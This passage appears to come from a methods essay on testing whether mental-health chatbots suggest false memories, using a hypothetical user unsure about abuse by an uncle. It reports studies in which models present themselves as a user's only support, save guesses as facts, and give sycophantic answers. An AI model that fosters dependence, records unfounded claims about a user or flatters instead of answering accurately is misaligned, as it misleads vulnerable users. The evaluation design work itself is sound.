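Chen used the method to study how far small open models present themselves as a user's only support. Once a conversation had established this stance, it persisted through later neutral exchanges, even after Chen removed the instructions that had produced it, but a single assertion lost about 80% of its effect with each exchange. Beliefs about an uncle might follow either pattern. Chen also found that human raters agreed well about extreme replies but hardly at all about those in between. A general score for "suggestiveness" would probably have the same problem, which is a reason to count specific things instead.

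The last measure is whether the chatbot saves an accurate note, such as "User asked whether she was abused" rather than "User was abused by her uncle." Existing memory tests cover only part of this. The invented memories in *OP-Bench* come from the user, not from the chatbot's guesses. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied 40 people who talked to an AI diary companion for four months. With the whole history available, the model answered 79% of direct questions about earlier conversations correctly but mentioned only 8% of the same facts when a user alluded to them. Asking a chatbot what it knows about the uncle is therefore a poor guide to how a bad note will affect ordinary conversation, so the test should include a later chat about something else.

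Telling a model to be careful with its stored memories may not be enough. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an instruction to be cautious raised one small model's rate of sycophantic answers to factual questions from 45% to 53%. When asked "Are you sure?", models often repeated an answer that their stored memories had distorted.

Simulated users also make the task too easy. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that they disclose more than real people and are more easily satisfied. A real woman might hint for weeks before mentioning her uncle. Clinicians can rate the conversations for realism, but *VERA-MH* (2026), another mental health safety test, warns that clinicians may be comparing the conversations with therapy sessions, and people are usually more direct with chatbots than with therapists. One improvement is to give simulated users hidden motives, as *A clinically validated framework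 for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) does. One of its users wants permission to keep avoiding people and must never admit it. A similar user could hope to hear that her uncle abused her and never say so.

A simulated user has no childhood and can't form a false memory of one, so the test would measure what a chatbot suggests, not how many people would believe it. To measure belief, researchers would need to suggest a harmless made-up event, such as getting lost in a shop, to volunteers.
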